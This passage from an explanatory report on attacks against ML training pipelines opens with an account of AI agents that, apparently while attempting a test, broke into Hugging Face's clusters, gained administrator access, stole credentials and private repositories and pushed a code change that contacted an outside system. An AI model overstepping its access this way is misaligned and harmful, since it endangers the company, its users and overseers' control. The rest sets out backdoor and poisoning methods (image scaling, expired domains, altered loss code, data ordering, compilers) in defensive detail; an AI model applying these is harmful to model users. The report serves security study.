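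The agents eventually ran code on 41 workers. An agent used one of them to gain full control of the underlying machine and then entered other clusters, the groups of machines that run Hugging Face's services. The agents went from a single worker to administrator-level access across several clusters in less than 13 hours. They collected credentials for the company's private network, cloud accounts, code repositories and messaging platform, and downloaded four private code repositories.

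On 13 July the agents changed the code in a private repository and submitted the change as a draft. This triggered an automated build, which ran a small program that contacted an external system. Someone closed the draft, and the change was never released. If an attacker got a similar change into one of the company's published libraries, it could run in other people's training jobs.

Hugging Face's monitoring, which uses language models to sort alerts, detected the intrusion. Its engineers recovered about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. They analysed the logs with GLM-5.2, a model they could run on their own machines, because the safeguards on commercial models had blocked requests containing real attack commands. The company announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. Four days later OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents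 had stored elsewhere, and on 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible.

Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (small applications that users host on the site), and verified that its published packages and container images were clean. The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seemed connected to ExploitGym or CyberGym, a related benchmark. The agents did write to public dataset repositories, but they did so to pass on commands and store stolen files. These findings rest mainly on Hugging Face's own checks, but they fit the agents' apparent goal, since poisoning a model would not have helped them pass the test.

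The 14 users' accounts had permission to write to Hugging Face, so an intruder with a different goal could probably have used them to alter at least those users' models or datasets.

The workers were preparing previews and did not train anything. A training job that followed the same HDF5 pointer would have read its own secrets as training examples, and the attacker would have needed another way to see them. The template flaw would be more dangerous in a training job, because the attacker's code could send the secrets out itself or alter the training data. Willison (2026) reports in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* that Hugging Face's engineers thought a human could have found and used the same flaws without an AI, only more slowly.

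### Pictures that change when they shrink

A dataset can also poison a model through software that is working normally. The image-scaling attack does this by hiding one picture inside another.

Take a row of sixteen light grey pixels, each with a brightness of 200 on a scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white). Suppose the library shrinks the row to four pixels by keeping every fourth one, starting with the first. An attacker who knows this darkens only the first and ninth pixels, to 20.

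| | Full-size row | Keeping every fourth pixel | Averaging each group of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 200 200 200 200, 200 200 200 200, 200 200 200 200, 200 200 200 200 | 200, 200, 200, 200 | 200, 200, 200, 200 |
| Altered | 20 200 200 200, 200 200 200 200, 20 200 200 200, 200 200 200 200 | 20, 200, 20, 200 | 155, 200, 155, 200 |

Changing two of the row's sixteen pixels makes half of the shrunken row dark. In a whole picture, the library skips rows as well as columns, so it keeps only one pixel in sixteen. An attacker can therefore control the entire small picture by changing about 6% of the pixels in the large one.

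Averaging removes most of this control. The first group in the altered row averages (20 + 200 + 200 + 200) / 4 = 155, which is only slightly darker than before. Even a black pixel would lower the average only to 150. In a whole picture, where each group has sixteen pixels, it would lower the average only to about 188. To get a value of 20 in the small picture, the attacker would have to darken nearly the whole group, and a reviewer could see that at full size.

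Hiding the change helps an attacker because backdoors often require pictures whose labels look wrong, such as a stop sign labelled "80 km/h". *Decamouflage* (2020) gives an example from face recognition. The attacker submits what looks like a photograph of a system's administrator, so the person collecting the data sees nothing wrong with the administrator's name on it. After scaling, the picture shows a face with the trigger, and the model learns to recognise anyone with the trigger as the administrator. Gao and colleagues point out that the attacker doesn't need control over the labelling.

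Besides the backdoor with the black square, Quiring and Rieck tried an attack in which every label stays correct. The attacker picks one picture, say of a dog, for the finished model to mistake for a cat, and blends a faint copy of it into many pictures of cats:

X′ = 0.3 Z + 0.7 X,

where Z is the dog, X is a cat and X′ is the blend. The model comes to associate that dog's features with the label "cat". Normally a reviewer could notice the ghostly dog in the blended pictures. Quiring and Rieck used scaling to hide it, so that the full-size pictures showed ordinary cats with a little noise. They tested 50 random pairs of classes. The attack succeeded more often as they added more altered pictures, and hiding the blend made it only slightly less effective.

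Detection worked better on the hidden blends than on the black square, which changed too little of the picture for either detector to detect. Both detectors shrink a picture, enlarge it again and compare the result with the original. One compares the number of pixels at each brightness, and it caught 94.5% of the hidden blends while wrongly flagging 1% of clean pictures. The other caught 48.2% at the same rate of false alarms. But when Quiring and Rieck adjusted the hidden picture's range of brightness to match the visible one's, both detectors did much worse.

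The network was so small that the success rates may not hold for large modern models, but the pixel trick doesn't depend on the model.

### Links that change after publication

An attacker still has to get pictures into the dataset, and for many web datasets this is cheap. Large image datasets are often lists of links with a caption for each picture, because the maintainers can't afford to store the pictures or have no right to distribute them. Everyone who uses the list downloads the pictures again, sometimes years after the list was made.

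In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) studied what happens when the domains in these lists expire. Anyone can buy an expired domain and serve any picture from the old links. The researchers call this split-view poisoning because the maintainer and the later user see different content at the same link.

An attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the pictures in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, about 41,000 or 75,000 respectively, by spending $60 a year on expired domains that hosted them. For $1,000, they could have controlled at least 0.05% of LAION-400M or 0.10% of COYO-700M. Older datasets tend to contain more expired domains, and $1,000 would have bought control of at least 0.61% of FaceScrub, a 2014 collection of faces. New datasets contain some too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release, 0.1% of its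 pictures were already on expired domains that an attacker could buy for less than $1,000.

The attacker can't change the captions, which are part of the published list, so Carlini and colleagues searched cheap expired domains for pictures whose captions already suited the attack. They replaced 1,000 of these pictures in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model that matches pictures with text. The replacements made up 0.00025% of the dataset, but the model gave a chosen picture the attacker's label 60% of the time. In another test, they tried to get an image generator's safety filter to flag a harmless picture as unsafe, and succeeded more than 90% of the time.

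People were still using the old lists. The researchers bought six domains for each of the ten datasets they studied, answered every request with "not found", and counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They found no sign that anyone had carried out the attack. In CC-3M, an older list of 3.3 million pictures, the one suspicious domain was serving advertisements. The evidence for LAION-400M is weaker. Over four million of its domains had at least one changed picture, and the team could inspect only a few thousand, so they could have missed a small attack.

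Download tools could prevent this by comparing each picture's hash with the one the maintainer recorded when compiling the list. Only two of the ten datasets, FaceScrub and PubFig, came with cryptographic hashes when the team began. For each of those two, only one of the six most popular download scripts could check the hashes.

The maintainers of six of the datasets, including LAION-400M and CC-3M, have published SHA-256 hashes of their images since the researchers contacted them. The researchers also added an optional hash check to img2dataset, the tool that made about three quarters of the download requests they saw. But Falcon RefinedWeb and two other datasets came out without hashes after the first version of the paper.

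The check throws away a lot of good data, which is one reason to leave it off. Of CC-3M's 3.3 million pictures, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million of those matched their original hashes. Websites often resize or recompress their pictures, and either change produces a completely different hash. A perceptual hash, which stays about the same after small changes, would keep more pictures. But an attacker can design a poisoned picture to match the original's perceptual hash, so Carlini and colleagues don't consider it a real defence.

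Hashes also can't help if the poison is already in the official copy. Wikipedia publishes copies of its English edition twice a month and works through the articles in a predictable order. An attacker could edit an article just before it was copied, and the copy would keep the edit even if a volunteer removed it from the site minutes later. Without editing any articles, Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of them this way, though bans and limits on editing would reduce the number. They suggested that Wikipedia hold each copy back for a day and apply corrections from trusted editors before releasing it. They estimated that editors undo about 90% of malicious edits within a day, compared with 50% in the first five minutes.

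### What a new version repairs

Updates help most when the software that reads a dataset has an ordinary bug. OSV's *CVE-2026-66007* describes one in Hugging Face's datasets library, which did not properly check the file names in a dataset's metadata, so a name could point outside the dataset's folder. OSV's *CVE-2026-65010* describes another, in the library's code for unpacking archives. If an archive contained a symbolic link to another location, the library would follow it and write files there. An attacker might use this to replace a checkpoint or a script on a training machine. The maintainers have fixed both flaws in the code. OSV's entry for the second lists 5.0.0 as both the last affected version and the fixed one, so 5.0.1 or later is the safer choice.

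Version 4.0.0 of the library also ended the danger from loading scripts, but it stopped some older datasets from loading. In the forum thread *Cannot load Conll2003*, a user had this problem with a standard language dataset. One suggestion was to load a copy that needs no script. Another was to return to version 3.6.0 or earlier, which brings the danger back.

Updating Jinja2 would not have stopped the intrusion at Hugging Face, because the loader did not use the sandbox that version 3.1.6 repaired. Updating HDF5 would not have stopped it either, because HDF5 files have been able to contain pointers to outside files since 1998, and the feature worked as intended. Hugging Face fixed the problem by changing how its own software handles these pointers, and other organisations that open strangers' HDF5 files have to make a similar change. The HDF Group's *HDF5 was the mechanism, not the vulnerability*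 recommends rejecting outside storage unless a project needs it, giving the software that reads the files access to as few other files as possible, and keeping credentials off the machines that process them. In *HDF5 and the Hugging Face incident*, the group has been asking developers which features a special mode for untrusted files should block.

For image scaling, an engineer has to choose a method that averages all the pixels, which many libraries call "area". Updating the library won't help if the training script still selects a method that skips pixels. Averaging also doesn't reveal whether someone tampered with the dataset, so a team that wants to know has to check for altered images separately.

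To protect a dataset distributed as a list of links, a team needs a version of img2dataset that can check hashes and a list that includes them. It then has to turn the check on and accept the loss of data. Hugging Face's maintainers also ask users of the datasets library to pin each dataset's revision, which means requesting one exact version of its files. This protects pictures stored in the dataset itself. If the dataset contains only links, pinning keeps the list the same, but the pictures can still change.

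## How can attackers reach training through the services that run and record it?

Besides the framework, a large training run depends on several services that start the job, connect the machines that share the work and record the results. These services take instructions over a network, so an attacker who can reach one may not need a malicious file.

| Service | What it does | What write access could allow |
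|---|---|---|
| Job scheduler | Finds free machines and starts training jobs on them | Running any program on those machines, or stopping and replacing someone else's job |
| Distributed-training link | Carries updates between machines that train one model together | Sending false updates or, in some systems, commands |
| Notebook server | Lets engineers write and run code in a browser, often on a GPU machine | Editing the training code and reading any passwords in it |
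| Experiment tracker | Records each run's settings, measurements and output files | Changing a setting that a later run will reuse, or swapping a checkpoint |
| Model registry | Keeps numbered versions of finished models and marks the one to use | Sending other teams to a different model |

Suppose the road-sign team's script reads the dataset's location from the tracker. An attacker who edits just that one entry can make the next run train on a copy that includes the mislabelled stop signs.

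### Ray and its missing login

Ray is an open-source system that runs Python programs across a cluster of machines. According to the PyTorch Foundation, which now hosts the project, people use it for data processing, training and running finished models. An engineer submits a job through Ray's dashboard, a web page for managing the cluster, or through the programming interface behind it. Ray then runs whatever commands the job contains.

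By default, this interface had no login, so anyone who could connect to it could submit a job. Bishop Fox (2023), a security company, reported the problem, now listed as CVE-2023-48022, to Anyscale, which develops Ray, on 28 August 2023. A researcher, Bryce Bearchell, sent similar reports to a bug bounty platform at about the same time, but the platform closed them because Anyscale considered the behaviour intentional.

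Anyscale explained in *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) why it had not added a login to Ray. Ray exists to run any code its users send, so in Anyscale's view a flaw that lets someone run code gives nothing new to a person who can already reach the dashboard. Anyscale argued that protection has to come from the network around the cluster, and it feared that a login would give users a false sense of security. It fixed the other four flaws researchers had reported and promised to add a login later as an extra layer of defence.

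Requiring a login would not have solved every problem, because Ray's *Security* page warns that Ray does not isolate the jobs in a cluster from each other. A legitimate user, or an intruder who has taken over one job, could therefore interfere with another user's training run.

But Anyscale's position works only if users know they must restrict network access themselves. In *Thousands of publicly exposed Ray servers compromised*, Oligo Security reported that the industry experts it spoke to had not known about the job interface. Many ready-made templates for installing Ray also made the dashboard listen on every network connection, which could expose it to the internet. And because Anyscale disputed the CVE, many security scanners did not flag it.

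### The ShadowRay campaigns

Oligo found in early 2024 that attackers were using exposed clusters to mine cryptocurrency. The first miner it noticed dated from 21 February, but the address the miner contacted had been accepting connections since 5 September 2023. This suggests, but does not prove, that the attacks began before the flaw became public. The *ShadowRay* entry in MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods, uses Oligo's September date.

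The attackers also opened remote command lines and copied password hashes. The clusters contained access keys for databases, cloud accounts and Hugging Face, and some of the Hugging Face keys let the holder overwrite existing models. Oligo warned that attackers could have infected models during training, but reported no such case.

The number of organisations the attackers reached is unclear. Oligo's headline refers to thousands of servers, while its text describes hundreds of compromised clusters, each with many machines. Censys' *Anyscale Ray Dashboard RCE vulnerability via API CVE-2023-48022* (2024) counted only 315 affected hosts worldwide. The counts may differ because one exposed host can give access to a whole cluster.

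Anyscale responded with a free tool, described in its *Update on Ray CVE-2023-48022*, that tests whether outsiders can reach a cluster's ports. Anyscale warned that the tool could miss some open ports. The problem did not affect clusters that Anyscale hosted for customers, because they already had a login.

In November 2025 Oligo found a second campaign, by different attackers. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes how the attackers used Ray's own scheduling to run their program on every machine in a cluster. Infected clusters then searched the internet for other exposed clusters and attacked them. To avoid notice, the program used only about 60% of a cluster's processors and hid its GPU use from the dashboard. It also shut down rival groups' miners.

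Every 15 minutes, the infected machines checked a GitLab repository for a new version of the program. GitLab removed the repository on 5 November, and by 10 November the attackers had moved to GitHub. When GitHub blocked their account a week later, they opened another within two hours.

One compromised cluster had more than a thousand machines. On another server, the attackers could reach shared storage with 240 GB of compressed source code, models and datasets. Lumelsky and Elbaz found that the attackers had stolen database passwords, but did not report any altered models. Mining cryptocurrency paid the attackers directly, whereas poisoning a model would have taken more work and might have earned them nothing.

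Lumelsky and Elbaz also counted more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, up from a few thousand in 2024. The count includes some honeypots, which are decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers, and Oligo had confirmed only a portion of the other servers as vulnerable or compromised. Oligo sells software to detect such attacks.

### How Ray got a login

Ray 2.52.0, released in November 2025, added a login based on a token, a secret shared by every machine and user of a cluster. Saglam (2025), in *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray*, acknowledged on Anyscale's behalf that relying on the network alone was "not ideal for shared or cloud-hosted deployments". But the login was off by default, which VulnCheck's *Anyscale Ray Token Authentication Disabled by Default Insecure Configuration* treated as a flaw and rated 9.3 out of 10. OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025)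 lists the advisory's CVE number as rejected or withdrawn in December 2025.

The same version of Ray fixed another flaw, CVE-2025-62593, which affected developers who ran Ray on their own laptops. Ray checked the label a browser uses to identify itself in order to block requests from web pages, but a page could change that label in Firefox and Safari. An attacker could combine this with a trick that made the browser treat the attacker's site and the local copy of Ray as the same site. The attacker could then run commands on the laptop of a developer who opened a malicious page or merely saw a malicious advertisement.

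On 17 August 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added this flaw to its list of those known to be under attack and gave federal civilian agencies three days to deal with it. Versions 2.52.0 and later have the fix. *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing* (Saglam, 2026) points out that the token would also have stopped the attack, because a web page cannot read or guess it. The flaw is a good reason not to rely only on a closed network, since a browser inside the network also opens pages from outside.

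Ray 2.59, released on 2 October 2026, turned the login on by default for clusters on a single machine. But one common way of starting a cluster still leaves it open, with a warning, if no token exists yet. According to Ray's documentation, version 2.61 extends the default to all clusters and closes this gap, though users can still turn the login off.

Despite these changes, NVD's *CVE-2023-48022 Detail* still marks the vulnerability as disputed. OSV's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023) lists only versions 2.6.3 and 2.8.0 as affected and gives no fixed version. Later versions also accepted jobs without a login by default, so a team running one of them could check the list and wrongly conclude that it is safe.

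The ShadowRay attackers got in without a password, so even a simple login, on by default, would have stopped most of them. Anyscale was still right that a login can't replace a closed network. The login token never expires, gives its holder full control of the cluster and travels unencrypted unless the user adds encryption.

### PyTorch's links between machines

PyTorch's distributed features also rely on a closed network. When several machines train one model, each usually works on its own share of the batch and calculates how the weights should change. The machines then average their results over the network, so they all make the same change.

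According to PyTorch's security policy, its distributed training features are for internal communication only. They do not check who is connecting or encrypt messages. They accept connections from anywhere and run the work they receive, so anyone who can reach them may be able to run code with the permissions of the person who started the training job. Under the policy, PyTorch does not guarantee protection on untrusted networks, and users are responsible for restricting access.

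An attacker who could alter one machine's messages might also poison the model without running any commands or changing the dataset or training script. If eight machines average their values for a weight, adding 8 to one machine's value raises the average by 1, and all eight machines apply the result.

PyTorch's maintainers justify the lack of checks by the need for speed. This argument is stronger for PyTorch than it would be for Ray's job interface, because training machines may exchange updates many times a minute and any delay slows the whole run. An engineer submits a job only occasionally and would hardly notice a login check. Engineers also don't need to reach the links between training machines from their laptops, so those links are easier to close off.

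### Flaws in trackers and registries

Most trackers and registries have logins, but these often fail to limit what a user can do. In November 2024 JFrog reported finding 22 flaws in 15 machine-learning projects over a few months. It also counted 15 critical CVEs in MLflow over two years, compared with two in Jenkins, a long-established tool for building and testing software. JFrog blames the immaturity of machine-learning software. The individual flaws are better evidence than these totals, because JFrog sells security products and benefits when customers worry about such flaws, and because the number of CVEs depends on how hard people look for them.

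Weave, a tracking tool from the company Weights & Biases, had a flaw that let a user with a basic account read any file on the server (CVE-2024-7340). Weave let users download files from one folder, and it checked that the requested path started in that folder but not whether the path then led back out. One file on the server contained other users' access keys in plain text. With an administrator's key, the user could change the models in the company's registry. Version 0.50.8 fixed the flaw.

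ZenML Cloud, a service for managing training pipelines, had a flaw in its role system. A user with view-only access to another organisation's server could create an administrator role in their own organisation and name the other server in it. ZenML accepted the role, which gave the user control of the server's models and stored passwords. The company fixed the flaw promptly, and it has no CVE number because it was in an online service.

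Mage, another pipeline tool, gives some users a command line in the browser. It checked that a user's login token was valid and then checked the user's role, but it skipped the role check if an administrator had deleted the user's account. A former user who had never had access to the command line could therefore use it until the token expired, by default 30 days after its creation (CVE-2024-45187).

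JFrog also found a flaw in Deep Lake, a database that can hold training data. Deep Lake inserted the name of a requested dataset into a system command without checking it, so anyone who could choose the name could add their own commands (CVE-2024-6507). Version 3.9.11 fixed this.

In 2025 Zero Day Initiative reported a more serious flaw in MLflow, which could let an attacker without an account run code on the tracking server (CVE-2025-11201). The server did not properly check file paths when someone created a model. A tracking server often has access to the storage that holds checkpoints and finished models, so an attacker who controlled it could replace those files.

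### From a stolen password to a replaced model

Attackers can also reach a registry without exploiting any flaw. *Becoming the trainer*, by Brett Hawkins, describes several routes that all begin with stolen credentials. Hawkins's team, IBM's X-Force Red, has used these routes when companies hired it to test their defences by attacking them.

In one attack path, the attacker phishes an employee, gains wider permissions on the company's network and reaches a data scientist's computer. Credentials stored there give the attacker access to the data scientist's notebooks on Azure ML, Microsoft's service for training models. One notebook contains the MLflow password in plain text, which lets the attacker download the company's models.

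An attacker can also get in through the source code. The attacker finds an access token for the company's code repository on a shared drive and uses it to edit a file in a training project. The training system automatically fetches and runs the latest code, which gives the attacker a command line on the training machine and access to any passwords stored there. This may be the most useful route for poisoning, because the attacker has already changed the code that trains the model.

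Hawkins also replaced finished models on Azure ML and on SageMaker, Amazon's equivalent. The SageMaker attack needed read and write access to files in Amazon's storage service, but only read access to SageMaker itself. The registry showed where each model's files were. Hawkins downloaded a model that used pickle, added code to it and uploaded it to the same place, which left the registry entry unchanged. When someone deployed the model, the code ran and opened a command line for the attacker.

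Hawkins calls this model poisoning, although the attack used the model file to break into the machine that loaded it and did not change the model's predictions. But an attacker with the same permissions could have uploaded a model with a backdoor in its weights.

Updating SageMaker would not have helped, because the service worked as intended. Hawkins recommends restricting who can write to the storage and checking whether model files have changed. A hash kept in the registry and checked at deployment could have exposed the swap, since the attacker could read the registry but not edit it.

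## What can an attacker's code do to a model while it trains?

An attacker who can run or edit code inside a training job can make that code create poisoned examples in memory without changing the stored dataset.

In *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020), Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tested how well this works. Their attacker changes one part of a training library and then has no further contact with the victim. They call the attack blind because the attacker never sees the training data, the running job or the finished model. The attacker does know roughly what the model is for, such as recognising objects in photographs, and which designs the victim might use. An intruder who can run commands inside a job can do everything this attacker can, and can also look at the data.

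The attacker alters the code that computes the loss. This code already handles the model, the current batch and the correct labels, so nothing else needs to change. Loss code is also hard to check. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov looked at fairseq, Transformers and fast.ai, which were then the three most popular PyTorch projects on GitHub. Each had several loss computations for specialised tasks, and the automated tests checked only the shape of the result, not its value.

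### Two losses in one number

The altered code first computes the ordinary loss for a batch of pictures, ℓ_main. It then copies some of the pictures, adds the trigger to the copies, gives them the label the attacker wants and runs the model on them too. This gives a second loss, ℓ_backdoor. The code returns a weighted sum of the two:

ℓ = α₀ ℓ_main + α₁ ℓ_backdoor,

where the coefficients α₀ and α₁ are not negative and add up to 1. The script treats ℓ as the ordinary loss and changes the model's weights to lower it, so the model learns its real task and the backdoor together.

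The coefficients are hard to choose. If α₁ is too small, the model doesn't learn the backdoor, and if it is too large, the model gets worse at its real task and the team may notice. The right balance depends on the data and the model. Attackers who controlled the training could try several values and keep the best, but a blind attacker has to write the code in advance and never sees the results.

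Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov therefore had the code calculate the coefficients during training, using the multiple gradient descent algorithm (MGDA). A gradient is a list with one number for each of the model's weights, showing how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. To lower the loss, training moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction. MGDA takes the gradients of the two losses, g_main and g_backdoor, and finds the coefficients that make the combined gradient as short as possible:

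minimise ‖α₀ g_main + α₁ g_backdoor‖², with α₀ + α₁ = 1 and neither below 0.

For two tasks there is an exact solution, which Sener and Koltun (2018) give in *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization*:

α₀ = (g_backdoor − g_main) · g_backdoor / ‖g_main − g_backdoor‖².

If the result is below 0 or above 1, the code uses 0 or 1 instead.

A model with only two weights might have g_main = (3, 0) and g_backdoor = (0, 1). The numerator of α₀ is then (−3, 1) · (0, 1) = 1 and the denominator is 9 + 1 = 10, so α₀ is 0.1, α₁ is 0.9, and the combined gradient is (0.3, 0.9). For a small step, each loss falls in proportion to the dot product of its own gradient and the combined gradient. That product is 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 for the main loss and 1 × 0.9 = 0.9 for the backdoor loss, so both fall equally fast. With coefficients of 0.5 each, the combined gradient would be (1.5, 0.5), and the main loss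 would fall nine times as fast as the backdoor loss.

The method matters more when the tasks conflict. Suppose g_backdoor is (−1, 1), so that the two losses pull the first weight in opposite directions. Equal coefficients give a combined gradient of (1, 0.5), which lowers the main loss but raises the backdoor loss. MGDA gives coefficients of about 0.29 and 0.71, and both losses fall at a rate of about 0.53. *Federated Communication-Efficient Multi-Objective Optimization* (2024) describes MGDA as aiming to maximize the smallest improvement across all tasks. If no direction improves every task, the shortest combined gradient is zero.

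Fixed coefficients did only slightly worse than MGDA when Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov compared the two on a model that reads two-digit numbers and has two backdoors. One trigger makes the model add the digits and the other makes it multiply them. With three equal, fixed coefficients, the model read 94.5% of numbers correctly, multiplied correctly 94.0% of the time and added correctly 93.1% of the time. With MGDA, the figures were 96.0%, 95.5% and 95.2%. An attacker who guessed equal coefficients would have done well here, but could not have known that in advance.

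### What the backdoored models did

The main results compare each model trained normally with the same model trained using the altered loss.

| Model's task | Trigger | Intended effect | Accuracy on the real task, normal → attacked | Backdoor success, normal → attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising objects, trained from scratch | Pattern of nine pixels | Answers "hen" | 65.3% → 65.3% | 0% → 99% |
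| Recognising objects, fine-tuned | One pixel | Answers "hen" | 69.1% → 68.9% | 0% → 99% |
| Recognising objects, fine-tuned | A toy in the scene | Answers "hen" | 69.1% → 68.7% | 0% → 99% |
| Judging film reviews | The name "Ed Wood" | Answers "positive" | 91.4% → 91.3% | 53% → 98% |
| Counting faces | One pixel | Identifies four people | 87.3% → 86.9% | 4% → 62% |

The object models were ResNet18s, fairly small image networks, trained on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million pictures in 1,000 classes. When a model was trained from scratch, the altered code added the backdoor only after the loss had fallen below 2. For the toy, the code drew coloured rectangles on the training pictures, and the researchers tested the model with photographs of the real toy at a zoo.

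The attacker doesn't have to tamper with anything once the film-review model is in use, because any review that mentions Ed Wood triggers the backdoor. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov point out that a similar backdoor could affect a filter for abusive comments or a program that screens job applications. The normal model's 53% is unsurprising, since a model that can output only "positive" or "negative" will often output "positive" even without a backdoor.

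The face-counting model is more worrying. It normally reports how many people are in a picture, which could be useful for measuring how busy a room is. When the trigger is present, the same five possible answers instead show which of four chosen people is there, if any. The attack is far from reliable, with a success rate of 62%. It is also less blind than the others, because the altered code has to identify the people in the training pictures to teach the model to recognise them, either from the files' metadata or by running a face recogniser.

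The attack slows training and uses more memory. An ordinary batch needs one forward pass, in which the model computes its answers, and one backward pass, which computes the gradient. The attack adds one forward and two backward passes, and the extra forward pass also fills memory with intermediate results. An attacker can reduce the extra work by calculating the coefficients once and reusing them, which leaves only the extra forward pass, or by attacking only some batches. In the film-review test, the code altered one batch in ten and replaced half the examples in it, and accuracy on the real task stayed within about 0.3 percentage points of normal. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov argue that users would recognise the slowdown only if they knew how long the job should take, which varies with the hardware and batch size.

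They also evaded the main kinds of backdoor defence of the time, in some cases by adding a third term to the loss. Installing a clean version of the library would not repair a model already trained with the altered one, because the backdoor is in the model's weights.

### Poisoning a model by changing the order of its data

An attacker may not need to create false examples. Training scripts normally shuffle the data, and *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2021) stud ​ied what happens if an attacker chooses the order instead.

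The order of training batches matters because each step starts from the weights that the previous step produced. For example, suppose a model has a single weight, w, that starts at 0. Batch A has the gradient w − 1, which pulls w towards 1, and batch B has the gradient 2w, which pulls it towards 0. Each step subtracts half the gradient. If A comes first, w moves to 0.5 and B pulls it back to 0. If B comes first, w stays at 0 and A moves it to 0.5. Real training uses much smaller steps, so swapping two batches changes very little, and an attacker has to reorder many batches to have a larger effect.

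In the experiments, the attack code used the first epoch (one full pass through the dataset) to train a small model of its own on the same data. It then ranked the examples from easy to hard with that model and fed them to the real model in a harmful order. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, the real model normally reached 90.5% accuracy. Reordering whole batches lowered this to about 79%. Rearranging individual pictures, which changed the makeup of each batch, lowered it to between 26% and 31%, and even those scores came from the first epoch, before the reordering began. On a set of news articles, reordering batches had almost no effect, but three of the four ways of rearranging individual articles lowered accuracy from 91% to between 57% and 66%.

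A team would notice most of these failures. But Shumailov and colleagues also planted backdoors. Their code made a batch of pictures with the trigger but did not train on it. Instead, it calculated the gradient that this batch would have produced and searched the genuine data for a batch with a similar gradient:

choose genuine data X to minimise ‖∇L(X_trigger) − ∇L(X)‖.

Training on X then pushes the model's weights in roughly the direction the poisoned pictures would have pushed them. The code picked the best of 300 random batches, and most models learned the backdoor after three to five such batches.

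This worked less well than ordinary poisoning, in which the training pictures contain the trigger and the backdoor succeeded more than 99% of the time. Guessing would succeed 10% of the time. The best trigger was a flag-like pattern that affected 30% of the picture. When the code could use the real model to calculate gradients, this backdoor succeeded 91% of the time with batches of 32 pictures but only 69% with batches of 128. When the code had to use its own small model, success ranged from 49% to 68%, depending on the batch size. A second trigger, made of white lines, never succeeded more than 34% of the time. Results also varied widely with the class the attacker wanted the model to choose.

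Still, hashing every picture as the loader reads it would catch simpler attacks but miss this one, because every picture and label is genuine. A team would have to check how the script chose each batch. Shumailov and colleagues add that the attack code could be outside the framework, in the operating system, the disk, the software that manages shared storage or the code that fetches data in advance.

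### Random numbers

Shuffling depends on random numbers, which software usually generates with a fixed formula that starts from a number called the seed. Anyone who knows the formula and the seed can work out the whole sequence. *One RNG to Rule Them All* (Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi, 2026) compared how the major frameworks generate random numbers and found no agreed practice. Some code took its seed from fixed text or the computer's clock, either of which an attacker might guess.

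Besides shuffling data, frameworks use random numbers to set a new model's starting weights, to crop and recolour pictures so that the model sees more variety, and for dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. According to Prabhu and colleagues, an attacker who controls the cropping and recolouring could plant a backdoor that preserves the model's accuracy, and one who controls dropout could make the model worse at recognising chosen classes. Other researchers had already demonstrated several of these attacks separately.

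Guessing a seed is not enough for most of these attacks, however. It would tell an attacker the order of the batches, but the attacker must alter the random-number generator or the code around it to change that order. The main exception is an attack on differential privacy, a method that adds random noise during training to hide individual records. An attacker who can predict the noise may be able to remove it and reconstruct private data.

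Tampering with a random-number generator can be hard to detect. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023) tested two attacks on randomised smoothing, which adds noise to an input many times to certify that small changes won't alter a model's answer. One attack replaced the usual noise with another kind, which a statistical test could detect. The other flipped selected bits, and the standard tests from the US agency NIST, with their default settings, were very unlikely to detect it. Both attacks produced certificates that overstated how robust the models were, and neither changed the training.

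### Compilers that change the model

A machine-learning compiler translates a model into a program that runs quickly on a particular chip. In *ImpNet*, Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) altered the compiler TVM so that it added a backdoor during translation. The training data and the model's weights were clean, so inspecting them would not reveal the backdoor.

The compiled program looked for a pattern of repetition in its input. In one demonstration, the model was meant to flag harmful text, and the trigger was a particular spacing between uses of the word "and". A violent threat with that spacing passed as harmless. The pattern does not occur anywhere in Wikipedia, so a team testing the model on ordinary text would almost certainly miss the backdoor. It always worked when the trigger was present and had no effect otherwise.

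Retraining the model does not remove this backdoor if the team then uses the same compiler. Compiling the clean weights with a clean compiler would remove it, so this is one of the few kinds of poisoning that reinstalling software can undo. The attacker also needs a lot of access. Clifford and colleagues assume the attacker controls the compiler, or at least the part for one type of chip. An attacker might gain that control by distributing a tampered copy or by persuading the maintainers to accept a malicious contribution. *(A)iSpy* (2026) suggests that an attacker could also publish a malicious extension that promises to make models faster, since PyTorch and ONNX Runtime, a program for running ONNX models, both accept extensions that can rearrange a model's computations.

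*Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to backdoor a model without a malicious compiler. Compilers rearrange arithmetic to save time, and this changes how numbers round. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each addition rounds back down, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. But when the researchers compiled three ordinary models with three compilers, the outputs changed by less than one part in a million and the models' chosen answers stayed the same.

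The researchers then built models that amplified these differences when the trigger was present. Before compilation, the trigger had no effect and four backdoor detectors found nothing. After compilation with an official, unmodified compiler, the backdoor worked every time in tests on six models. The rearranging is part of what makes compilers useful, so there is no ordinary bug for a patch to remove. The team would have to test the compiled model as well as the original.

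Chen and colleagues also examined 100 of the most popular models on Hugging Face and found "natural triggers" in 31 of them. These were inputs for which the model's two leading answers were almost tied, so a rounding difference could change the model's answer. Nobody had planted them, and calling them backdoors seems an exaggeration.

Both compiler attacks take effect after training, when a team prepares a model for use. Teams also use compilers to speed up training. Clifford and colleagues note that this offers further ways to attack, but they did not test any.

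### Code that leaks training data

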